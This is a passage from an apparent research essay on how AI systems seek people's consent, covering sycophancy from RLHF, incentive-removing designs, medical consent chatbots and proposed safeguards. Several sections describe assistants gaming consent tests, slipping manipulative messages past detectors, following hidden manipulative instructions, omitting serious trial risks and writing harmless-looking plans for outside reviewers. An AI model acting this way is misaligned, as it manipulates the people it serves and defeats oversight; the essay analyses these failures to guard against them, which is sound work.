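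Those models were following instructions, but training can create a similar incentive without any. Developers commonly train models on human approval, and a rater's approval then has the same role as Ana's yes. In 2024, Williams and colleagues found that models trained on this kind of feedback learned to target the users most open to manipulation, as Jiang and colleagues recount. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) mentions that OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

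Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a mild preference for agreement can grow into something like this. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the main model trains to produce answers that the second one scores highly. In the idealized version that they analyze, the chance of an answer after training follows a simple rule:

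chance after training ∝ chance before training × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favors answers with higher reward. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's mistaken belief 30% of the time, and raters' habits have led to a reward of 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the mistake. After training, the model will agree 54% of the time if β is 1, 76% if β is 2, and 90% if β is 3. Reward gaps like this one were common in their experiments and shifted the model's behavior in every setup.

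Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing. In the example, a penalty of 1 would bring the rate back to 30%. But designers need to know when a user's belief is false, which they can often establish for matters of fact. It would be much harder to label cases where someone said yes but would have said no under fair conditions.

One experiment, however, suggests that a developer can optimize a model for persuasion without making it more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people read texts on ten political issues. Training a small model to imitate persuasive arguments made its texts more effective than an earlier version's by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training, on pairs of arguments where one had proved more persuasive, added only 0.03, which could easily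 be chance. Both stages used the same collection of arguments, so there may have been little left to learn. The study also rewarded persuasion directly rather than approval, so it doesn't contradict the work on flattery.

### Making the consent pass a test

Designers might reward the assistant only for valid consent, judged by tests like those an assessor would run. The assistant would then score 10 points only if Ana agreed and her consent passed those tests. The figures below are invented.

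| What the assistant does | Chance she agrees | Chance that a yes passes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the first wording | 90% | 30% | 2.7 |
| Uses the second wording | 40% | 90% | 3.6 |
| Prepares her for the test, then uses the first wording | 85% | 80% | 6.8 |

The test does some good, since the second wording now beats the first. But the assistant's messages also affect its payoff through the test result, so it has a control incentive over that result too and does best by coaching her.

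Even a very accurate test can fail when an agent searches for whatever gets past it. Suppose the assistant can choose among 900 honest messages and 100 manipulative ones, and the test passes all the honest ones and catches 95 of the manipulative ones. An assistant that picked at random from the messages that passed would manipulate Ana about once in 181 attempts. If the five manipulative messages that passed are the most persuasive, an assistant that picks the message most likely to get a yes will manipulate her every time.

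In a discussion of Byrnes's post on empowerment, one reader expected a capable AI to look for messages that would produce the behavior it wanted without triggering its own manipulation detector. Another replied that an AI that sincerely aimed not to manipulate people, by those people's own standards, would have to fool itself to do that. The reply is correct about such an AI, but nobody yet knows how to reliably build one, and rewarding it for getting a yes would make that harder.

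Real detectors are much worse than the one in the example. Jiang and colleagues trained some to recognize replies that exploited a customer's situation, and the best were right 79 percent of the time. General-purpose models judging the same replies were right at most 62 percent of the time. When companies told the assistant to hide its aim, detectors could barely tell whether a sales push came from the company's instructions, scoring 53 on a scale where guessing scores 50. More varied training raised that score to 84. None of the assistants had been trained against the detectors, and such training would presumably lower all these scores.

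It is also unclear what a detector should look for. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how far it changes what people believe and do. According to Jiang and colleagues, the study of 10,101 participants found that the first doesn't reliably predict the second. A test that counts suspicious tactics might therefore flag clumsy messages and miss effective ones.

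### Paying the same for a yes and a no

If tests only add targets, designers could try to remove the payoff. The simplest way is to give the assistant 10 points whether Ana agrees or refuses. Both wordings are then worth 10, and it has no reason to prefer either. (Researchers who want AI systems to accept being shut down call related designs utility indifference.)

However, the two rewards have to match what the assistant expects. Suppose markets look promising and it expects 12 points from managing the money, while a refusal still earns it 10. The first wording is worth 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 10 = 11.8 points and the second is worth 10.8, so the assistant again prefers the first. If it expected only 8 points from managing the money, it would prefer her to refuse and would choose the second wording, which would be worth 9.2 points, compared with 8.2 for the first.

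*Corrigibility Transformation* suggests a way around this, although it addresses a different problem, that an AI may resist changes to its goals. The method builds a new version of a goal from predictions of the reward the AI would earn if it could prevent those changes without losing any reward, so the AI gains nothing by actually preventing them. A similar scheme for Ana would score each wording by what the assistant would earn if it already had her permission, while still requiring it to obey her real answer. Both wordings would score 12, or both would score 8, and the reward for a refusal would not need repeated adjustment.

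An assistant that gains nothing from a yes also gains nothing from asking well. It might send the shortest message, or one that confuses the person it is asking. This is a smaller fault than choosing a message for its effect on the answer, and a clerk who reads out a dull form has the same fault, but the designers would still need to give the assistant some other reason to be clear.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) ranks an agent's goals instead of balancing them. Deference to people, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness and low impact all come before the task, and no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure on any of them. This would stop Ana's assistant from lying to her for 10 points. But both of its wordings are true, so unless the goal of low impact counted the difference between them, the task would decide and the assistant would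 use the wording with the 90% chance.

### Leaving her mind out of the calculation

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what an agent should do with it and easy to harm by deliberate influence. People's preferences are a leading example. Instead of telling an agent which preferences to encourage, they would have it ignore any payoff that reaches it by way of those preferences. For Ana, the calculation might go as follows:

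1. The designers choose a default message, such as a bank's standard form, and estimate that 45% of people like Ana would agree after reading it.
2. For each message it might send, the assistant works out its score as if Ana were in the state of mind that the default would have produced.
3. Both wordings therefore score 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, and the persuasive one has no advantage.
4. Effects that don't pass through her mind still count, so the assistant may prefer a message that costs less to produce.

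This removes the control incentive but doesn't require the assistant to leave Ana's mind unchanged, so the assistant may still change it by accident. For example, it will send a short message that happens to frighten people if doing so saves half a point in costs.

The design is safe only if the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut however much someone fumbles with it. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable, but admit that proving stability for any system is an unsolved problem. Willingness to hand over savings may be less stable, since most people have more practice arguing about politics than responding to requests for their savings.

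Designers can estimate the effect of a single step by experiment, but Farquhar and colleagues show that they generally can't do so for effects that unfold over several steps. For those, they would have to rely on a model of how the person would have developed. The design therefore suits one request better than a year of small remarks, where Ana most needs protection.

### Asking for approval of a different action

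DeepMind researchers proposed decoupled approval in 2020 for systems that could tamper with the feedback they learn from. At each step, the system picks one action to carry out and independently picks another to ask a supervisor about. The supervisor's rating applies only to the second action. If the first action flatters the supervisor, the inflated rating goes to the second, so training doesn't favor flattery.

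Designers could use this method when they train an assistant on reviewers' ratings. The assistant would send one wording to a test customer while a reviewer rated another. But the reviewer has to read a wording to rate it, and a persuasive one may sway the reviewer too. The method also can't apply to the request itself, because Ana's yes both permits the arrangement she was asked about and earns the assistant its points.

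### Measuring against an AI that does nothing

In 2024, the AI safety researcher Max Harms proposed penalizing an AI for changing people's values at all. The AI would estimate what someone would come to value if it did nothing, and the penalty would grow the further its plan moved the person's values from that estimate. Harms acknowledged that he had no formal way to tell advice from manipulation, and that his penalty would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy.

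Byrnes objected that plain facts can also change what people want. In the comments, Harms replied that his penalty concerns terminal values, the things people care about for their own sake, not their plans for getting them. An AI may tell someone that a store is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it shouldn't tell them intense stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes then added a note that he might have overstated his objection, though he said the distinction was too abstract to build into the kind of AI he works on.

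Harms's distinction works well for facts about fees, which change Ana's plans but not her values. Unfortunately, the wording with the 90% chance doesn't change her values either, so the penalty wouldn't apply to it. The year of small remarks is harder to classify. If she comes to find money tedious, her values may have changed, or she may only have a new opinion about how to spend her evenings.

Doing nothing is also an odd standard of comparison. Suppose Ana's cousin is about to spend a month playing on her fear of being poor in old age, which would change what she cares about. If the assistant does nothing, she will end up frightened, so the penalty would discourage it from reassuring her. Harms accepts that the original version has this flaw and suggests comparing only what would happen over the next moment. The assistant could then protect her from the cousin, but each of its own 52 weekly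 remarks would also look harmless, because each moves her by only one point.

Harms has since told readers to discard the larger formula that contained this penalty, except as a cautionary tale. Another part of the formula could have rewarded an AI for making the world as bad as possible, and the researchers who read it had not noticed the flaw.

### A robot that waits

In a 2019 post, AI safety researcher Abram Demski took another approach. He imagines a household robot that acts only when it is confident that its owner wants something done and understands the consequences. It waits for her to read the instruction booklet. It asks questions about her commands only once she has agreed to discuss them, and it doesn't pry into her private life, even though knowing more would help it serve her. It doesn't have to ask permission for every movement, because it can infer some consent. For example,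 it adds cream to her coffee if she always takes it that way.

Demski's robot treats consent as a limit on what it does, so it hasn't failed if its owner never gives an order. He makes the same distinction for conversation, using the example of a golem that hates its life but has convinced itself otherwise. He thinks one might talk with the golem about what it wants, but should not set out to convince it that it wants to die.

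A considerate person behaves this way, but the sketch leaves out what would keep a robot doing so. If its makers reward it for finishing chores, it gains from having an owner who consents easily and from judging too readily that she has consented. Demski himself points out that the robot also has to work out what people believe and want, which may be as hard as learning their values outright, the task he had hoped to avoid.

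### Asking everyone she might become

A commenter on Byrnes's post tentatively described an idea from ARC Theory, an AI alignment research group. The AI takes an action only if the person's future selves would on the whole approve of it, counting the selves that would result from every action the AI could have taken. Those selves can ask an honest AI what happened to them and what would have happened otherwise.

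Ana's assistant could ask her plainly, use the persuasive wording, cultivate a wish to delegate, or leave her alone. Each option leads to a different future Ana, and each of the four gets a vote. The Ana with the cultivated wish is glad of it, but if the other three object, the plan to cultivate it loses three to one. Because no single future Ana has a veto, the assistant could usually do something, whereas the strictest of the notions that Carroll and colleagues compare would usually require it to do nothing.

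The result depends on how the designers list the assistant's options. If they listed eight slightly different ways of cultivating the wish as separate options, the eight resulting Anas could outvote the other three. The commenter recognizes that someone would have to weight the actions sensibly and decide how to combine the votes. They also expect the scheme to give terrible results for extremely intelligent systems if it relies only on future humans.

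### Can an indifferent agent explain anything?

Several of these designs try to make an AI indifferent to what people conclude. Byrnes likes much about this idea but rejects it because such an AI couldn't explain anything new and difficult. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to discover true things about the world, especially about AI's own dangers, and make people understand them. He wants something like a "disagreeable nerd" that notices where its listeners are confused and plans how to clear up their confusion.

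Some readers would allow influence within limits. One suggested that an AI could help people understand the questions they had asked, without considering what they might do as a result. It could state any larger concern openly, in a note that people could follow and dispute, instead of slanting its explanation. Another reader asked how the disagreeable nerd would know that it wasn't a well-meaning conspiracy theorist, who also badly wants to be understood. Pure indifference would at least protect people from an AI that is sincere but wrong.

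Byrnes's objection applies less to a request to manage savings, because that involves no new science. Designers could reward Ana's assistant only for how well she understands the request. Before she decides, an independent examiner might ask her ten questions about the fees, the risks and the alternatives, and the assistant would get a point for each correct answer and nothing for her decision. If people typically got six right after the first wording and eight after the second, it would use the second. It would still have a control incentive over her beliefs, but mostly over beliefs she would want to be correct.

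The examiner would have to choose the questions carefully. If all ten came from the 40 facts that favor the arrangement, Ana could get full marks without hearing any of the other 60. The assistant shouldn't see the questions beforehand, or it could teach her only the ten answers.

### When the company still gains from a yes

Even if designers build an agent that gains nothing from a yes, a company can later give it a reason to seek one. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, adding one sentence to the company's instructions was enough to give an assistant a goal, and 14 of the 15 models followed it. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option in at most 2.1 percent of its replies under any version of the instructions. A model can evidently resist such instructions, so buyers could reasonably ask for one that does.

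A company could also restore the incentive without giving any instructions. Suppose it tests ten versions of an assistant, none of which gains anything from a yes, and the share of customers who agree happens to range from 40% to 60%. If the company keeps the version that gets 60%, tests ten variations of it, and repeats this every month, it will eventually have a very persuasive assistant, although no version ever tried to persuade anyone. To prevent this, the company would have to choose between versions by something other than how many customers agreed, such as how many of the examiner's questions the customers could answer.

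## Using language models to help patients and research participants decide

*Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (Jang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical chatbot rewarded for patients' understanding rather than their agreement. The chatbot explained hospital discharge notes to simulated patients, who then took a test, and their scores determined its reward. After training, it wrote at about a seventh-grade reading level, down from nearly eleventh grade. In a test with human volunteers, it taught them better than non-experts did.

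A patient reading a discharge note isn't being asked for anything, but someone who explains an operation or a drug trial usually wants a decision as well. Patients can validly consent to surgery despite knowing far less than the surgeon, so medicine is a good place to test whether AI can narrow a gap in knowledge without exploiting it.

### What patients are supposed to get

British doctors once decided for themselves what to tell patients. Since the 2015 ruling in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, they have had to discuss the risks that matter to each patient (Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues, *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, 2025).

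Patients usually consent to an operation over two conversations. They first decide on surgery with the surgeon, and later someone goes through the details and gets a signature. Hospitals often leave the second conversation to a junior doctor, sometimes on the morning of the operation. *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynecology, nearly 90 percent of whom had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks.

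Clinical trial volunteers normally receive a written information sheet and talk to a researcher. Ethics boards control the sheet's wording but largely leave the conversation to the researcher, according to Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting research consent*. The sheets are long and legalistic and require an eleventh-grade reading level. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, say that the sheets are failing.

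People can miss basic facts about a treatment when deciding whether to consent. In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* (2026), 91 people took part in a simulated consultation about a cancer treatment that could not cure the disease. Only 35 percent of those with an English-only form understood that the treatment was not a cure, compared with 60 percent of those with a bilingual form.

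### From plainer forms to Consent-GPT

*Large Language Models in Informed Consent* (Bierer, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven uses for language models, including rewriting forms in plain language, translating them, running a chatbot that discusses the study, and "teach-back", in which the patient explains the plan in her own words to reveal any misunderstandings.

Researchers first studied consent forms. *Large Language Model-Based Chatbot vs Surgeon-Generated Informed Consent* (Decker, 2023) found that a chatbot described the risks of surgery about as well as surgeons' documents did. Later, GPT-4 simplified forms from 15 American medical centers, lowering their median reading level from about grade 14 to grade 9. But *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review from October 2026, notes that none of these document studies showed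 that patients understood more. In a Korean study of liver surgery, a model's edits made the text easier to read, but reviewers thought they made the descriptions of the risks worse.

Text written by models can also still contain invented information. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (2026), three rheumatologists scored consent texts for 70 patients without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had written them. The AI's texts had a higher median score than the doctors' (60 versus 50), but 27 percent of them contained invented information, compared with none of the doctors'. A patient would have little chance of spotting the invented part in a fluent, well-organized form.

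The 2023 paper "Consent-GPT" is named after an imaginary app that would take over most of the junior doctor's conversation with the patient. Jane, a patient who wants her tubes tied, could question the app at any time in the weeks before her operation. It would send her doctor a transcript and refer any concerns it couldn't resolve. On the day of the operation, the doctor would briefly check what Jane had learned and whether she still agreed.

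### Understanding, calm and satisfaction

Few studies have tried anything like this with real patients. In *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026) found 33 studies of AI and informed consent, but AI helped obtain consent in only five of them. Most of the others graded AI's answers or documents for accuracy and readability, which describe the text rather than anyone's decision.

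The best result on understanding comes from a 2023 Turkish trial by Aydin and colleagues. Patients who asked a GPT-3 model about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, understood its risks better than patients who went through the usual process with a doctor, but they were no more satisfied. In a Canadian trial, men who talked to ChatGPT before a vasectomy consultation needed about three minutes less with the clinician. The clinician also thought they understood the operation better, though this was an impression rather than a test of what the men knew.

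Gan, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT’s role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, randomly assigned 60 patients awaiting knee replacement to ordinary consent or consent with ChatGPT. Staff typed in each patient's questions, and the doctor interpreted the answers. Among the 55 who completed the study, the ChatGPT group were less anxious afterward (10.5 versus 12.8 on a 21-point scale) and more satisfied with their preparation (4.2 versus 3.4 out of 5).

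Gan and colleagues didn't test what the patients knew. Lower anxiety before surgery is welcome, but it is weak evidence of better consent, since Dougherty's sedated patient was also calm. The patients also knew which group they were in, and some may simply have liked the extra attention.

Patients' sense of being prepared has similar limits. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave 802 American adults one of two kinds of chatbot before a doctor's appointment. Of those who answered a survey, 74 percent felt prepared after using a chatbot that followed a structured plan, compared with 57 percent after using an ordinary one. Doctors also rated the structured conversations as more thorough. But patients' and doctors' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated.

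These results give modest support to the idea that AI can improve consent where the gap in knowledge is large. A chatbot can answer questions at any hour and at any reading level, which helps a patient learn more of what her doctor knows. But the evidence from tests of understanding is limited, and none of it concerns a system whose operator wanted the person to give a particular answer. Explaining angiography also does not reduce the kind of advantage that Kumar's babysitter had.

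### Why more agreement isn't better consent

In some studies, participants are asked about understanding and willingness together. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (2026) describes one in which more than 80 percent of participants reported better understanding and greater interest after reading GPT-4's summaries of consent forms for cancer trials. More usefully, Gouda (2026), in *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, measured comprehension and the rate of consent as separate outcomes and found that adding videos to an electronic form changed neither.

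The two can easily move in opposite directions. Suppose researchers invite 100 patients to join a trial, and 40 of them would want to join if they understood it.

| How the researchers ask | Join, of the 40 who would want to | Join, of the 60 who would not | Total who join | People who give the wrong answer for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing form | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Clearer explanation | 37 | 3 | 40 | 6 |
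| Persuasive chatbot | 39 | 46 | 85 | 47 |

The clearer explanation reduces enrollment by a fifth, but far fewer people end up with an answer they would reject if they understood the trial. If confusion had mostly frightened people away, the clearer explanation would have increased enrollment. The persuasive chatbot has the highest enrollment and the worst consent, so enrollment doesn't show how good the consent is. As Allen and colleagues point out in their paper on research, enrollment also depends on factors like staffing and how easily people can get the information, so it can't show how much pressure a chatbot exerted either.

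### Messages about cancer screening

In a trial reported in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) measured how far AI changed people's intentions to be screened, but not whether it improved their understanding. They recruited American adults aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for colorectal cancer, and analyzed results for 915 of them. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to have a stool test and how likely they were to have a colonoscopy within a year, spent at least three minutes with the material they received, and then gave both ratings again.

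| Group | What participants received | Gain in stool-test intention beyond control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A short story unrelated to screening | – |
| Expert material | A medical journal's summary for patients | 7.5 |
| Single AI message | A GPT-4.1 text tailored to details such as age and gender | 12.9 |
| AI chatbot | A GPT-4.1 conversation using motivational interviewing, a counseling style that draws out people's own reasons for change | 13.8 |

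All three kinds of material also increased people's intention to have a colonoscopy, but the AI did no better than the experts. Among people whose intention to take the stool test started at 50 or below, the single AI message multiplied the odds of ending above 50 by 5.3, compared with 2.5 for the expert material. If 10 of every 100 such people would have ended above 50 anyway, about 37 would do so after the AI message and 22 after the expert material.

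Two clinicians checked 100 of the AI's messages and found them all accurate and appropriate. But the single messages relied more on social norms, such as responsibility to one's family, than on facts (2.1 versus 1.4 for prominence, on a scale from 0 to 3). Sehgal and colleagues also asked about 13 possible reasons for hesitating, and none of the materials detectably changed how important people considered them. Many participants apparently became more willing without becoming less worried, perhaps because they had found new reasons to go ahead.

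Nobody tested whether the people who received the message understood screening any better, or followed up to see whether they got screened. The result is still encouraging for a public health campaign, since screening saves lives and anyone can decline the test later. A clinic would have a weaker case for using the same message to obtain consent for the test, because an appeal to family duty doesn't tell a patient what the test can miss.

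### A sponsor that needs volunteers

The company paying for a drug trial needs people to enroll, and it may also supply the chatbot that explains the trial. Allen and colleagues worry that drug companies could use such a system to put subtle pressure on volunteers, which would require only a suitable instruction to the system.

*Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication via Large Language Model–Based Frequently Asked Questions Rewriting* (Chuan, 2026) tested a fairly mild form of AI persuasion. GPT-4o answered common questions about clinical trials, with instructions to write simply and with empathy and to encourage participation "by providing positive evidence". Its answers had a seventh-grade reading level, compared with eleventh grade for health organizations' own answers, and their tone scored 0.88 rather than 0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1. Among 440 people, those who read GPT-4o's answers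 improved their opinion of taking part by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.13 for the others. The effect was tiny and barely reached statistical significance. But the same sentences that used plainer language also promoted participation, which a readability score would not detect.

Other instructions can do more damage by leading a model to omit serious risks. In a study by Rudra and colleagues, summarized in TU Braunschweig's *New paper*, ChatGPT-5 wrote three consent texts for the first human trial of a cancer treatment. The standard and strictly neutral texts disclosed serious risks, including bleeding and a disturbance of the heart's electrical rhythm. The text that nudged people toward enrolling left these out and emphasized close monitoring and the value of contributing to science.

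A research team can create the same pressure without wanting to mislead anyone. UCLA's *ACCESS*, a pilot study of AI-simplified consent forms, mentions higher enrollment as a possible benefit of better comprehension. *From matching to facilitation* (2026) recommends that AI "reduce the consent burden" as part of getting more patients into trials. Confusion probably keeps some willing people out. But a team that picks the chatbot that enrolls the most people makes the same mistake as a company that picks the assistant that gets the most customers to agree.

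Bard defends her proposed ban as the only reasonable way to keep the promise America made, after the Tuskegee syphilis study was exposed, to people harmed in past research. Allen and colleagues would allow AI if it is no more and no less persuasive than a human researcher. That standard would be hard to apply because, as they concede, it may be impossible to monitor how much pressure human researchers exert. They also suggest that hospitals run their own models, mainly to improve accuracy. This would keep the sponsor from controlling the model's instructions, but a hospital that runs trials also wants volunteers.

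### Handing over the conversation

The argument for delegating consent to AI in ordinary care is that hospitals already delegate it to junior doctors, often badly. A patient with two weeks to question an app has more time than one who meets a junior doctor for ten minutes before surgery. Some people defer to authority or want to look like a "model" participant, and *RESPECT* (2026), a paper on a consent chatbot for research, suggests that talking to a machine might ease such pressure. Allen and colleagues say in *Consent-GPT* that hospitals may be ethically obliged to use AI if it proves better than junior doctors.

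The main argument against this use is that a text chatbot can't see a patient hesitate. In a sample conversation from the same paper, Jane says that the operation sounds risky but she doesn't want to upset her partner. The app tells her that the decision is primarily hers, and suggests discussing it thoroughly with her partner and perhaps talking to her doctor or a counselor. This is sensible advice unless her partner is pressuring her, in which case talking to him could make things worse. A good doctor might notice her expression and ask to see her alone. Allen and colleagues leave it to the surgeon to assess more closely whether a patient is acting freely, but the surgeon would first have to learn that Jane needs that assessment.

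The public is somewhat wary of consent obtained by AI. In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Allen and colleagues showed 376 British adults the same conversation about gallbladder surgery and told them that a surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI had conducted it. Of those told it was an AI, 63 percent strongly agreed that the consent was valid, compared with 89 percent for the junior doctor and 86 percent for the surgeon. Only 45 percent were strongly satisfied with the AI's process, compared with 82 percent for the junior doctor and 89 percent for the surgeon. Every group saw the same conversation, written by GPT-4, so the greater doubts about the AI can't have come from its content. Those doubts may still be reasonable, since consent can partly depend on dealing with someone who is answerable for what happens next.

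### Who answers for a mistake

Under British professional guidance, a treating doctor who delegates the consent conversation remains responsible for making sure that the patient has the necessary information and has consented. Allen and colleagues would keep this rule for AI and make developers share liability for faults in their software. They acknowledge that software can't take responsibility as a junior doctor can, by recognizing that a question is beyond her and bearing some of the blame for a mistake. For research, they and their co-authors suggest that no-fault compensation could at least spare injured volunteers from having to prove who was to blame. Some courts may reject delegation altogether. In 2017, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled against a neurosurgeon who had relied on his assistant to give a patient some of the information.

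Making the doctor responsible works best for false statements, because she can find them in the transcript, though checking every transcript would use up some of the time the app saved. Framing is harder to catch. *Accountability for large language models in health care* (2026) proposes that hospitals tell patients when AI is shaping how they receive information, and decide in advance who is responsible if its framing contributes to a poor decision. That person would need more than the transcript. A surgeon reading the transcript could correct a wrong infection rate, but she couldn't tell that the system had put the worst risk last because it predicted this patient would stop reading before the end.

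## Setting the procedure by which an AI system may ask

A surgeon reading a transcript can't detect that kind of choice afterward, so whoever runs the system has to prevent it before the system asks for anything. The ten steps below are a procedure for preventing it when a request is important. Most of them come from law, medicine or AI research. No study seems to have tested them together, and a good enough persuader could follow each step and still defeat its purpose.

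### 1. Decide whether the system may ask at all

When the stakes are high enough, a yes to a persuasive system is too little evidence of real consent, and a clerk with a form could ask instead. Someone other than the company that profits should decide which requests need this treatment, as an ethics board does for medical research. For example, a regulator might forbid AI systems to ask for irrevocable transfers but let them propose arrangements that people can cancel. Like a ban on cold calls, this protects even people who are bad at resisting persuasion.

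The drawback is that people miss good offers. Someone with $10,000 in an account that pays no interest misses out on $400 a year in interest if a 4 percent account is available but her bank's assistant may not suggest it.

A skilled system could get around the ban by getting people to ask instead. If Ana's assistant mentions every week how much time other people save by delegating, she may eventually ask it to take over, and the records will contain no request from the assistant. The rule would have to count her request, after months of such hints, as the assistant's own.

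### 2. Fix the wording and have someone else approve it

A fixed wording stops the system from searching for the sentence that will persuade a particular person. It also gives reviewers a definite text to approve, which Bard found missing in systems that adapt to each volunteer. Ethics boards already approve information sheets for clinical trials, but the poor readability of those sheets suggests that approval doesn't guarantee clarity, so reviewers should also test whether people understand the text.

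A fixed text can't answer questions. The system could answer common ones from an approved list and refer the rest to an adviser, though this would be slower and less convenient than a conversation.

A company could still write 1,000 acceptable drafts, try them on customers, and submit the one that gets the most agreement. The reviewer would see a clear and accurate request and approve it. Having the reviewer write the request would be safer.

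### 3. Bar personalization, and limit length and speed

An AI system that can't use what it knows about the person it is asking loses the advantage that a babysitter gets from long acquaintance. The evidence for this limit is weaker than the evidence for limits on length and pace, because the experiments hardly tested how much long acquaintance adds. When an AI was held to the same length and pace as human debaters, it lost its lead over them.

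Some personalization helps people. A patient who speaks little English needs a translation, and one who reads poorly needs a simpler text. Patients, rather than the system, could choose the language and reading level.

An AI system that obeys all these limits can still choose when to ask. The same 150 words, at the same pace, may be more likely to persuade Ana on an evening when she is tired. Either Ana or the rules should therefore set the time.

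### 4. Disclose the asker's interest and its forecast

Under this step, Ana would learn before answering that the company earns $2,000 a year if she agrees, and would see the assistant's forecasts for both wordings. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) classes a lack of transparency as a "process harm", meaning a wrong in how someone is persuaded, regardless of the outcome.

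Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another, and proposes "extreme transparency" requirements. For Ana, that could mean seeing the assistant's instructions and planning notes as well as its forecasts. Tarsney also proposes defensive systems that annotate AI statements with context. Such a system might note, for instance, that a figure for average returns leaves out fees.

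Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested similar annotations in an October 2026 experiment, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 American adults ask a chatbot for advice on topics such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them toward something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. About half the participants saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, along with tags under its replies identifying the kind of pressure it was using. These participants could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

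| Average result | Without disclosures | With disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the belief the chatbot was promoting (0–100 scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Increase in confidence (0–100 scale) | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Trust in the chatbot's good intentions (1–7 scale) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Advice seemed biased (1–7 scale) | 4.3 | 5.6 |

The disclosures were simple, but they reduced the shift in belief by 78 percent. They affected people's trust in the chatbot more than their intention to follow its advice, and consent is closer to following advice than to trusting the chatbot. Even with the disclosures, 40 percent of participants' messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 percent challenged the chatbot's motives.

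Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the same warnings would put people off honest advice too. If so, the warnings would reduce agreement without making a yes more informative. It is also unclear whether the detailed explanations helped or most of the effect came from the first warning.

The tags were accurate because the chatbot recorded its plan before each reply, including any tactic it intended to use. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two researchers who labeled 100 replies agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more than chance would predict. Outsiders would therefore need the asker's own records, but an asker that expected outsiders to read its plans might write harmless-looking ones.

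Disclosure also has drawbacks. In early interviews, people found a panel listing every tactic overwhelming and rarely used it. People may also stop noticing warnings they see too often. Smith and colleagues worry about creating a "protective honeypot", an interface that makes people feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulative system. They recommend giving people clear ways to leave.

The forecast could itself persuade Ana. If she hears that 90% of people like her agree, she may take it as a recommendation. She should see both figures, preferably from someone other than the assistant, as with conflicts of interest.

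### 5. Supply an independent adviser

An adviser can tell Ana what the AI left out, although the undue influence cases show that independent advice sometimes makes no difference. Two hours with a human adviser at $250 an hour would cost $500, a quarter of the first year's fee, and the adviser might still be less persuasive than the AI.

An AI adviser would be cheaper, but it might only add a second persuader. The optimizing asker in the earlier examples got a yes from 98% of people who would endorse the proposal and 90% of those who wouldn't. An adviser rewarded for refusals might lower those figures to 54% and 46%. A yes would then be only 1.17 times as likely from someone who would endorse the proposal as from someone who wouldn't, so it would still be almost no evidence of what the person wants. The overall result would look balanced if the two groups were equal in size, because half of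 all people would agree.

An adviser rewarded for people's understanding might instead bring the figures to 90% for endorsers and 30% for non-endorsers, making endorsers three times as likely to say yes. An AI adviser can therefore restore some balance if it gains nothing from either answer.

Tarsney argues that defensive systems that aren't agents can provide an important layer of protection even against more powerful agents. This is plausible for factual claims, because checking a statement about fees takes less skill than persuading someone. Such a system would help less with Ana's original request, since both wordings were true.

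The AI system could satisfy this step by recommending an adviser it expects to approve the request. Or the company could supply an adviser that it calls independent but that is built on the same model, and so might miss the same things. Someone other than the system or the company should choose the adviser and give it access to the records.

### 6. Impose a delay

Waiting gives a temporary influence time to fade. Unlike a statutory cooling-off period, this delay comes before the person agrees, so her savings stay as they are if she forgets about the matter. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) similarly suggests adding friction to chatbot conversations, because people easily get used to deception built into defaults and suggestions.

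Evidence for a particular length of delay is weak. The AI's effect on policy opinions had mostly faded after five to ten months, but that doesn't show how much would remain after two weeks. A delay can also cause someone to lose a good offer or, in medicine, to die, so there have to be exceptions for emergencies.

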